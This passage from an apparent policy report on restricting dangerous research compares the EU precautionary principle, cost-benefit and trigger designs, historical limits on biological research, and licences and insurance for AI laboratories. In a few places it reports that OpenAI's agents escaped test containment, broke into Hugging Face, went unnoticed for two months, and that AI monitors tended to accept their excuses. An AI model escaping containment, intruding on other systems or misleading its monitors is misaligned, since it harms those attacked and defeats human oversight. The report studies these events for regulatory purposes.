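The Hugging Face intrusion supports part of their case, since the company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. Some EU governments have asked for similar preparation. In November 2026, Finland and Estonia called for an EU plan for responding to serious AI incidents, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary had proposed national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model, and a team of security-cleared evaluators.

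But resilience works only if people survive the initial harm and have time to respond, so it suits fraud and most cyberattacks much better than an engineered pathogen. The disagreement therefore depends on the last screening question, whether a defence would be ready in time. If it would, a regulator should fund the defence and leave the research unrestricted. Otherwise, some restriction is easier to justify. Incident reporting is useful either way.

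### The precautionary principle in EU law

EU law lets EU institutions act on incomplete evidence. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty does not by itself justify delaying protection against serious harm. The EU treaties mention the principle only for environmental policy, but the EU courts also apply it to public health and safety.

The Commission set out how it would use the principle in its *Communication on the precautionary principle* (2000). Officials must first identify a possible harm and have scientists evaluate it as fully as they can, including what they do not know. If politicians then decide to act, the measure should meet six conditions:

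- It is proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen.
- It treats comparable situations alike.
- It is consistent with earlier measures in similar fields.
- It takes account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting.
- Officials review it as new evidence arrives.
- It can assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

The last condition matters a great deal for AI. A law could require a developer to show that its test environment is secure, rather than leave an authority to prove that it is insecure. Drug companies already have to show that their medicines are safe.

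Two EU court cases give an idea of how much evidence regulators need before they act. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed, because it might breed bacteria resistant to human medicines, although the EU's own scientific committee had not found the evidence sufficient for a ban. Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued, and in 2002 the court upheld the ban but held that EU institutions may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. In 2018 the court annulled most of the EU's restrictions on the insecticide fipronil because the Commission had not assessed their costs and benefits.

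By this standard, a rule on containing AI agents during tests should be fairly easy to defend, since agents have already escaped and broken into another company. A ban based on the risk of human extinction would need a careful scientific account of how the research could cause it, because a survey of experts' fears might not satisfy a court.

Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* sets out a joint statement of 16 November 2026 in which the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers take a similar approach to AI. They argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. They would let lower-risk uses advance faster but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also want the EU to enforce the AI Act without weakening it, evaluate AI systems independently of the companies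 that make them, and learn from near misses.

This advice favours targeted control over a general slowdown and, like Collingridge, treats irreversibility as a reason for caution. It does not bind the Commission. The call for stronger safeguards concerns deployment, but OpenAI's agents escaped before any deployment. Human oversight can also fail. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) imagines a housing clerk who has 40 minutes to check a machine's ranking of 200 applicants, or 12 seconds for each. OpenAI's investigators had a similar problem in real life. The agents' records were so long that the investigators needed other AI models to read them, and those models tended to accept the agents' excuses.

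### A simple calculation

A regulator can compare the benefit of acting early with its cost by using four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the hazard is real.
- *q* is the probability that waiting would forfeit control.
- *r* is the share of the loss that the control would avert.
- *L* is the size of the loss.

If *C* is the cost of the control, the regulator should act early when

p × q × r × L > C

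The formula includes *q* because acting early has no advantage if the regulator could impose the same control later and it would work just as well.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the hazard is real and a 50 per cent chance that waiting would make it too late to control. Acting now would avert 40 per cent of a €10 trillion loss, a loss equal to roughly half of the EU's annual output. The expected benefit of acting now is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 × €10 trillion, or €100 billion. That justifies a targeted control costing €20 billion but not a broad one costing €300 billion. The broad control would not be justified even if it averted the whole loss, because its expected benefit would then be only €250 billion.

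These figures are illustrative. The table shows how far each would have to change, with the others held fixed, for a control to break even.

| Assumption | Value used | €20 billion control breaks even at | €300 billion control breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, hazard is real | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| *q*, waiting forfeits control | 0.5 | 0.1 | Impossible (above 1) |
| *r*, share of loss averted | 0.4 | 0.08 | Impossible (above 1) |
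| *L*, loss | €10 trillion | €2 trillion | €30 trillion |

The formula multiplies the four quantities, so halving any one halves the benefit. The quantities that people know least about therefore affect the result most. For *p*, a regulator might use the Forecasting Research Institute's medians for 2100, which are 2 per cent with slow AI progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress. The benefit would then be €40 billion or €200 billion, and in both cases the targeted control would pass and the broad one would fail. With the institute's estimate of 0.08 per cent by 2030 under slow progress, the benefit would fall to €1.6 billion and both controls would fail.

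No comparable survey exists for *q*. Barnett gives reasons to think it is high for frontier AI but does not estimate it. For care robots, *q* is probably low because their makers can recall them. If research moves abroad, *r* falls. If a European rule averted only 10 per cent of the loss, the benefit would be €25 billion, and the targeted control would barely pass. If the rule drove research to more dangerous laboratories, *r* could be negative. Several small errors can also compound. Halving *p*, *q* and *r* together cuts the benefit to €12.5 billion, and the targeted control fails.

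The value of *L* depends partly on ethics. Ten million deaths come to €10 trillion if each counts as a loss of €1 million. At €3 million each, the loss is €30 trillion and the broad control breaks even. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, every control passes, however expensive it is and however small the risk. The formula then no longer helps to choose between controls, and the regulator has to compare how much each one would reduce the risk.

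### Triggers and expiry clauses

A regulator can also write a restriction now that takes effect only if a trigger occurs, meaning a measurable event or test result specified in the law. This can make an expensive control worthwhile. Suppose the trigger for the €300 billion broad control has an 80 per cent chance of occurring if the hazard is real and a 5 per cent chance if it is not. If the chance that the hazard is real is 5 per cent, the overall chance of the trigger occurring is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 8.75 per cent, so the expected cost is about €26 billion. If the control averts 40 per cent of the loss, the expected benefit is €80 billion, which is 80 per cent of the €100 billion expected from starting today. The expected benefit then exceeds the expected cost, whereas starting today would cost three times the expected benefit.

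This assumes that the trigger goes off while control is still possible, which Barnett doubts. A sensible trigger would therefore go off before the danger arrives, for example when a model can do half the steps of a harmful task unaided. An earlier trigger produces more false alarms, which already account for more than half of the expected cost in the example. The regulator also needs inspectors, secure test facilities and legal powers before the trigger goes off, and someone other than the developer should do the measuring. OpenAI's agents were active for two months without anyone noticing, so a trigger based only on what a company reports could easily go off too late.

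The end of a training run is a much simpler trigger, because an inspector can verify a date more easily than a capability. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days for safety checks after each new model is trained, according to the Russian news site Nakanune. Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses new models, and it delayed training its next model by six weeks to strengthen security and alignment with human goals. But a fixed pause ends on schedule even if the checks are unfinished or the results are bad, unless the law lets the authority extend it. Such a pause also would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during the kind of testing the pause is for.

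An expiry clause ends a restriction on a set date unless legislators renew it. This limits the harm from a restriction based on a mistaken forecast or definition. Ignoring inflation and interest, a restriction that costs €5 billion a year would cost €20 billion if it lapsed after four years, but €300 billion if it stayed in force for 60. The clause also gives the restriction's supporters a reason to collect evidence that it works, because they will have to defend it when it comes up for renewal.

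Legislators often renew rules that were set to expire. The US Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions in the 2001 Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Legislators are more likely to properly reconsider a rule if the law requires an independent review several months before the expiry date and specifies what evidence would justify renewal. For a rule on testing AI agents, that evidence might include the number of escapes and near misses, how long each went unnoticed, and how many projects the rule delayed.

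## Learning from earlier restrictions on research

A trigger or an expiry date is useful only if people obey the restriction. Scientists and governments have been restricting research for more than fifty years, mostly in biology, so there is some evidence about when people obey. The record is mixed, and several well-known successes restricted less research than their supporters suggest.

### The recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75

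In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and join them to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee had no power to enforce its request. Several laboratories could have done the experiments, but no violation has come to light.

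The pause lasted about seven months, until some 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and replaced it with graded rules. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) made containment part of the design of every experiment, with stricter containment for greater estimated risk. Harmless work needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits.

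The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued binding guidelines for its grant-holders in 1976 and began to relax them two years later, as evidence grew that most of the work was safe. The best-known breach came in 1977, when several groups were racing to produce insulin in bacteria. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The public learned of the breach from the journal *Science*.

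The 1974 pause in some recombinant DNA experiments shows that researchers will stop valuable work for a few months if the pause is narrow and they expect to resume under rules they helped to write. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, which pay for their own research and compete for customers. The biologists depended on a few public funders and had almost no products to sell. Those who met at Asilomar also concentrated on accidents and did not address biological weapons, while the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to make them with the same technique.

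### US funding rules for enhanced pathogens, 2014–2026

Forty years later, biologists could not agree on a similar pause. In January 2012 Ron Fouchier and other leading influenza researchers voluntarily stopped trying to make H5N1 spread between mammals, but they resumed a year later while the argument over the risks continued. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. It could only ask privately funded scientists to stop. NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them.

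NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and a panel in the US health department began to review proposals one at a time. The panel worked in private, and the public learned from journalists in 2019 that it had approved two H5N1 projects, one of them at Fouchier's laboratory.

The government also depended on scientists to report what they found. One NIH grant went to the EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research charity that passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with a modified bat coronavirus had become sicker than mice infected with the original virus, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly as its grant required. EcoHealth denied breaking the terms. NIH also said that the viruses in the study were too different from the virus that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

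The US policy of May 2024, which was meant to take over from earlier policy, never took effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that universities had prepared for it to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, an executive order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it. They missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told *Reason* (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came out in July 2026.

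The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines by results instead of a list of germs. The definition covers work that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment, if this could have serious consequences for society. Work that might meet the definition goes to a single independent review body, which should decide within 90 days where practicable. If an experiment unexpectedly meets the definition, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

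The policy has two large gaps. Privately funded laboratories are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, because a wider ban would need an act of Congress. It also mostly exempts computer-only research, including the design of new biological agents, until someone proposes to make one. Some specialists object that the policy is too restrictive. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports their warning that restricting well-regulated research could leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks.

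A funding rule can stop work within days, as it did in 2014, but later governments can rewrite it just as easily, and scientists who disagree with it have little reason to defend it. It would also miss most frontier AI research. The duty to stop and report unexpected results would transfer well to AI, because developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it. A rule that covered only intended results would miss many of the dangerous ones.

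### Human cloning and the 14-day limit

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries soon banned reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby that is a genetic copy of another person. The Council of Europe opened a binding protocol against it for signature in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. Countries at the United Nations could not agree on a treaty because some also wanted to ban cloning for medical research, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The United States has no federal statute that specifically bans reproductive cloning.

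Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. The company Clonaid claimed in December 2002 that one had been born, but it never produced evidence. Bans on human cloning are only part of the reason for this apparent success. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 reconstructed eggs, so an attempt on humans would have meant many failed pregnancies and perhaps sick children. Few parents wanted a clone, and any doctor who tried would have risked disgrace even where cloning was legal.

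The 14-day limit on embryo research is better evidence. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed it in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. To work on human embryos, researchers need a licence from a regulator, which also inspects their laboratories. They may not keep an embryo beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, whichever comes first. Breaking the limit is punishable by up to ten years in prison. Many other countries adopted the same limit.

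For a quarter of a century the 14-day limit restricted almost no research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in the lab. Then in 2016 teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and ended the experiments to respect the limit. They could have continued and had a scientific reason to, so the limit probably changed what they did. But once it began to stop experiments, support for it weakened. The main international society of stem-cell scientists dropped its absolute ban in 2021, and the British regulator proposed an extension to 28 days in 2024.

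Scientists have also got around the limit by building embryo-like structures from stem cells, which lawmakers did not foresee when they worded it in 1990. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) quotes Sana Zakaria, who studies emerging technology at RAND Europe, as saying that synthetic embryos had "caught us completely off guard". Developers could likewise get around a computing-power threshold for AI by using methods that regulators did not foresee.

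### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It took effect in 1975, and most states have joined. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins except in types and quantities justified by peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. The treaty does not mention research, which is hard to divide into peaceful and hostile kinds, and it provides for no routine inspections.

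The Soviet Union was one of three governments chosen to hold the Biological Weapons Convention's official documents, yet it broke the treaty with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The programme included Biopreparat, an organisation whose civilian institutes hid work on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the extent of the programme after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. In 1994, outside scientists traced the Sverdlovsk deaths to airborne spores from the plant.

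Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could prove that it was obeying the treaty. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought the inspections would expose company secrets without catching cheats.

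In the treaty's favour, no government openly claims a right to have biological weapons, and the shame attached to them may have discouraged smaller states from acquiring them. US restraint is poor evidence that the treaty worked, because the United States had renounced these weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. The case suggests that AI rules should not rely on a developer's declared purpose when the same laboratory could do both permitted and forbidden work. Verification may still be possible for AI, because frontier training needs large data centres and a biological weapon does not.

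### Blinding laser weapons

In the early 1990s, several armies were developing portable lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned against them, and in October 1995 governments agreed to a protocol banning these weapons, which took effect in 1998. More than 100 states have joined. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the protocol as proof that governments can ban a weapon before it spreads.

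The protocol is narrow. It forbids states from using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but it does not forbid researching, developing or making them. It also permits range-finders and target markers that may blind someone by accident, and lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

The United States cancelled a laser rifle programme in 1995, and China, which had offered a blinding laser for sale that year, is thought to have stopped making it. No use of such a weapon in war has been confirmed since the ban. However, armies gave up little, because they had other ways to disable soldiers. The US Defense Department had also renounced the weapons some weeks before countries agreed the protocol, so the campaign against them may have mattered more than the treaty.

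The drafters succeeded partly because they banned designing the technology for a particular purpose, rather than the technology itself. That approach works better for hardware whose function an inspector can see than for a general-purpose AI model, which can acquire new uses after a software update.

### The call not to build mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules have a handedness, like gloves. All known life builds proteins from left-handed components and DNA from right-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. It could not evolve from ordinary life, but scientists might eventually build one.

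In December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Some of them had long hoped to create such bacteria themselves. They reasoned that immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules and might respond poorly to a mirror germ. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. In the worst case, it would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

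Adamala and colleagues thought that safeguards for mirror bacteria would be inadequate. Scientists could make the bacteria dependent on an artificial nutrient, but evolution, error or a later engineer could remove that dependence. Antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and field.

The recommendations separate the dangerous product from useful related research. Funders and regulators should not allow work that aims to create mirror bacteria, and nobody should make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Governments should also consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. Research on individual mirror molecules, which might lead to longer-lasting medicines, would continue, as would most work on building ordinary cells from scratch. Mirror bacteria could produce such molecules, but chemists can already make many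 of them without bacteria.

#### Its standing in 2026

The call has changed what scientists and funders say they will do. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related projects. Ireland found in February 2026 that several US funders had ruled out such work, while UK Research and Innovation had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but no major scientific body had declared one. The July 2026 US policy classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and bars federal funding for it.

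Ireland reports that the scientists behind the call believe nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, note that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. They think scientists who reject the warnings or trust their own safeguards may try, and that a government might want a weapon. They advise the United States to work with China, share its risk assessments, and promise not to build mirror life even if it suspects another country of doing so.

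Most of the disagreement is about where research should stop. The ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and a mirror version would remove a major obstacle to making a mirror cell. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists regard the mirror ribosome as a red line. Others want one for making medicines outside living cells. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the 2024 call, told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*) that regulators should not draw the line just before the point of disaster, because a small violation would then be enough to cause it.

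Scientists disagree about how dangerous mirror organisms would be. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that some mirror-image protein fragments provoke strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should still work. He expects drug-resistant germs to be worse. Researchers can test some of these claims with mirror molecules, without building an organism, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such experiments.

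The call has not yet faced a hard test, since most estimates put mirror bacteria at least ten years away. It also started from an unusually favorable position, because mirror bacteria do not exist and have few apparent benefits. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and gave their owners a strategic advantage. Frontier AI already exists and is useful, so AI developers would give up much more by stopping. The closest AI equivalent would be a specific capability that hardly anyone needs, such as planning a nerve-agent synthesis without supervision.

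### Features of the restrictions that held

Five features might explain the results: a clear line between permitted and forbidden work, little benefit given up, few laboratories able to do the work, breaches that others can see, and agreement among researchers. The table lists cloning and the 14-day limit separately because the evidence for them differs.

| Restriction | Bright line? | Little lost benefit? | Few capable laboratories? | Visible breaches? | Researchers agreed? | Result so far |
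|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Yes: named experiments | No, but the delay was short | Yes at first | Partly, through publication and colleagues | Mostly | No known breach |
| US funding rules on enhanced pathogens | No: the rules turn on expected results | Disputed | Yes | Rarely | No | Funded work stopped for a time; the rules kept changing |
| Reproductive cloning bans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, once a child was born | Yes | No confirmed case |
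| 14-day limit | Yes: a date and a physical sign | Yes until about 2016 | Yes: licensed sites | Yes, through inspection and publication | Yes, but less so since 2021 | No known breach in Britain |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Partly: purpose decides | No, in Soviet eyes | Yes at first | No | In public | A huge secret breach |
| Blinding laser protocol | Yes: designed to blind | Yes | Yes | Yes: victims and captured weapons | Not mainly their decision | No confirmed use in war |
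| Call against mirror bacteria | Yes for the organism, no for the steps | Yes | Yes | Doubtful until late | Mostly | No known project; too early to judge |

Having few laboratories to restrict helps only if someone can inspect them. All seven restrictions started with few laboratories, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which suffered the worst breach. Agreement among researchers is not enough to make a restriction work either. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, although most of his field thought such an experiment irresponsible. He worked largely in secret, used widely available techniques and expected fame. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, but only after the girls were born.

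Scientists observed the recombinant DNA pause even though they expected great benefits from the work, so a restriction on promising research can succeed if it is short and leads to rules under which most of the work can resume. It would be risky to infer that an indefinite ban on equally valuable research would hold. The insulin breach suggests that competition can push researchers to break even milder rules.

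The restrictions that failed or proved unstable covered work that people had strong reasons to continue and that outsiders could not easily observe. Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons and could hide them. Supporters of enhanced-pathogen research believe it saves lives, and outsiders can rarely tell what a virologist expects an experiment to produce. A clear rule may not help much in such cases, because people who want to break it can do so unseen. For AI, inspections and whistleblower protection are therefore at least as important as the wording of a ban.

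### Choosing cases and giving credit

Seven restrictions are too few to test five features, since almost any pattern could fit them. The selection also favours restrictions that worked. People still discuss Asilomar because scientists obeyed the pause, and they tend to forget calls that everyone ignored. In March 2023, for example, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced a pause in response. Leaving this letter out of a list of precedents makes voluntary restraint look easier than it is.

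Bans can also get credit for restraint that would have happened anyway. The best evidence that a restriction worked is a person or organisation that was able to do the forbidden work, wanted to do it, and stopped because of the rule. The embryo teams of 2016, the biologists who waited for Asilomar and the laboratories that lost funding in 2014 come close to this standard. The evidence that the blinding-laser ban worked is weaker, because armies may have lost interest for their own reasons, and the evidence for restrictions on human cloning is weaker still.

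A restriction can be useful even if someone breaks it. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty, but nobody can observe how many other states would have built these weapons without it. A regulator can still collect better evidence for future decisions. Before a restriction on AI research starts, the regulator could record which laboratories are able to do the work, which have plans and budgets for it, and what they expect to gain. If those laboratories later drop their plans, the regulator can ask them why and check whether the same work has appeared in another country or under another name.

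## Choosing between a ban, a pause, a licence and lighter rules

Restrictions on research have lasted best when they were narrow and placed little burden on researchers. Much of the research on the short list is valuable and hard to separate from harmless work, so a ban will often be the wrong choice. A regulator can instead pause the work, license it, send it to a review board, make laboratories insure against accidents, attach conditions to public money, limit publication, require reports, or pay for safer alternatives.

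### Proposals to regulate or give up AI research

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks. The proposals for society as a whole were to do nothing, bring AGI into existing legal and economic systems, regulate research, enhance human abilities, or give up the technology.

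Sotala and Yampolskiy found many problems with regulating research. A single country that refused to cooperate might cause the catastrophe, and limits in one country could encourage a rival to move faster. Developers who thought the danger exaggerated might follow the wording of the rules but ignore their purpose, and companies would lobby to shape them. Nobody had found a clear line between AGI and AI built for one task. Sotala and Yampolskiy still supported regulation, though they did not know which kind would work best, because governments had brought many technologies under international rules and an arms race over AGI seemed one of the worst possible outcomes.

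Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected giving up AGI altogether. The writer Bill McKibben had cited as precedents China's abandonment of seafaring in the 1400s, Japan's abandonment of firearms in the 1600s, and Western bans on the pesticide DDT and on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, and that DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably does not. They knew of no technology with as many uses that people had given up for good. That is a good argument against abandoning AI as a whole, but a weak one against banning a single dangerous capability that few people need.

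### Bans and pauses

A ban needs a definition that researchers can apply to their own work, because a vague one also deters harmless research. It also needs a way to find violations, since a ban that nobody can check stops only people who obey the law, and penalties that outweigh the rewards of breaking it.

Even supporters of a very broad ban have reservations about restricting research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit some AI research, but its drafters acknowledge that such restrictions are "normally a bad idea". They hope the restriction would do negligible harm outside AI, but say it might have to be "somewhat broad" within the field.

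A pause gives people time to do something specific, such as develop a safety test. If no one works on that task, the pause may end with nothing learned. Developers can also keep planning and buying equipment during a pause, so the research may move faster once it resumes.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe Wilson's proposal for a treaty, possibly the most detailed plan of its time. It would require states to regulate or temporarily prohibit research once a body of experts agreed that there was a "reasonable level of concern" about it. Experts disagree so widely about AI that they might never reach such an agreement, or their decision might depend mostly on who appoints them.

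### Licences and review boards

A licence suits research whose danger depends on how carefully people do it. A licensing authority can allow the work in a secure laboratory and refuse it elsewhere. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*.

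A licensing authority needs published criteria, inspectors and staff who understand the research. Without them, it has to trust the applicant's description of the project. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose addressing the shortage of expertise by requiring AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators, which governments would supervise. The private regulators could pay for scarce specialists, but they would also compete for customers, which could make them lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments while the sellers of those investments paid their fees. Governments would still need some of the expertise they lack in order to notice a lenient regulator. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that would choose its own regulator under this proposal.

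A review board judges projects one at a time before they start. In *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?*, Yampolskiy (2013) proposed boards of AI experts modelled on those that review medical research. The AI boards would separate proposals for ordinary AI with a limited purpose from work that might lead to AGI. Work that might lead to AGI could lose its funding or face a partial or complete ban, with a possible exception for research on safety and control.

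In 2013 most AI systems did one job, so this sorting would not have restricted most researchers. General-purpose models have since become central to the field, and a board that asked whether a project "may potentially lead" to AGI would now have to restrict a large share of AI research. The board would do better to ask about specific capabilities.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) bases its design on the committees that check the biological safety of experiments at American universities, and adds features of the committees that protect human subjects and laboratory animals. Biosafety committees are the better model for catastrophic risk because they consider people outside the experiment, whereas human-subjects committees mainly protect the participants.

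Boards in biology also ask whether scientists could get the same information in another way, a question that would work well for AI. According to *What next for gain-of-function research in Europe?*, European scientists who propose to make a virus more dangerous must show that there is no other way, and must justify the work to their institution, their funder, ethics committees and national authorities.

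A board fails if it can only advise, if its members depend on the laboratory they are judging, or if nobody reviews the project after approval. AI projects change direction quickly, so a board should approve a project up to a stated capability and require the researchers to return to the board before exceeding it.

### Scherer's doubts about regulating AI in advance

Licences and boards work only if an authority knows that a project exists. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015), the lawyer Matthew Scherer gave four reasons why AI projects might escape notice or understanding. AI development can be discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure. It can be diffuse, with people in several countries working on one component. The components can be discrete, made by separate teams at different times with no plan to combine them. The finished system can be opaque, so an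 inspector cannot tell how it works.

The most capable models now need enormous data centres, which they didn't when Scherer wrote, so discreetness is no longer a serious obstacle to regulating frontier training. It is still an obstacle to regulating smaller systems. Someone could build a robot chemist in a rented unit from a free model, second-hand robot arms and open-source control software, and none of the suppliers would know what the others had contributed. Opacity remains a problem for models of every size.

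Scherer proposed giving companies an incentive to have an agency certify their AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but the makers and sellers would be liable for harm even if they had been careful, and a victim could demand the full amount from any one of them. If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would have to prove negligence. Scherer had compared what legislatures, agencies and courts do well, a comparison summarised by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. Under his plan, the legislature would set the aims, the agency would judge the systems and the courts would settle the claims.

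Developers would then have a reason to come forward, so the agency would not have to find them all. But the incentive depends on the threat of damages, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it. Scherer's stricter liability would do little about accidents during research, because it would apply to commercial sales.

### Making laboratories pay for the risk they create

Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, proposed getting an independent estimate of the damage an accident in a dangerous research project might do, and including that cost in the project's budget. Their example was research that makes viruses more dangerous. Gryphon Scientific had put numbers on the risk of accidents in such research but could describe its benefits only in words, so nobody could subtract one from the other. The proposal doesn't require that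 calculation, because risk experts would set the cost and scientists would decide whether the research was still worth funding.

One version of the proposal requires laboratories to buy liability insurance and makes them liable for accidents even when nobody was negligent. In the other, a public body assesses the risk and collects a charge.

An insurer might base the premium for the robot chemist on the expected damage from a nerve-agent release. Suppose the chance of a release is 1 in 10,000 a year, as in the simplest fault tree, and a release would kill 200 people. If the legal value of a life is €3 million, the damage is €600 million and the expected loss is €60,000 a year. The insurer adds 50% for its costs and profit, so the premium is €90,000. A safety lock that fails a tenth as often would cut the premium to €9,000. The laboratory would buy the lock without an official ordering it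 to, as long as the lock cost less than €81,000 a year.

These invented figures also show why liability without insurance is too weak. If the laboratory owned only €50 million, it could lose no more than that. Its expected loss would be €5,000 a year instead of €60,000, so it would have little reason to buy the lock.

The method works much less well for a pandemic. At €3 million a life, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of expected deaths from enhanced influenza research at one laboratory comes to between €6 billion and €4.2 trillion a year. Fouchier's probabilities, applied to the same range of pandemics, give at most about €145,000. The charge would either end the research or hardly affect it, depending on whose estimate the assessor accepted.

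No insurer could cover the larger sums, so *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) accepts that the law may have to cap liability. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did something similar for nuclear power. It made operators buy as much insurance as the market would sell. They must now also share more than $10 billion of further costs, but need not set that money aside beforehand. A cap of €10 billion on influenza research would cut the expected cost of liability, at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, to between €1 million and €10 million a year. The public would bear more than 99 per cent of the expected loss. Farquhar and colleagues consider a regulator essential where liability is capped.

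In *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, Pielke proposes allowing risky pandemic research only if private insurers agree to cover it. This would make insurers a licensing authority. They might refuse cover for reasons unrelated to safety, because modelling a rare accident for a handful of customers could cost more than the premiums would earn.

Insurance also does little about misuse. If a terrorist used a published method, the victims would struggle to prove which paper had helped. A public charge avoids this problem because the authority collects it in advance, but laboratories would press the authority to set it low. Either insurance or a charge could discourage laboratories from reporting accidents. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers to raise a laboratory's premium because it reported an accident.

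#### What European liability law covers

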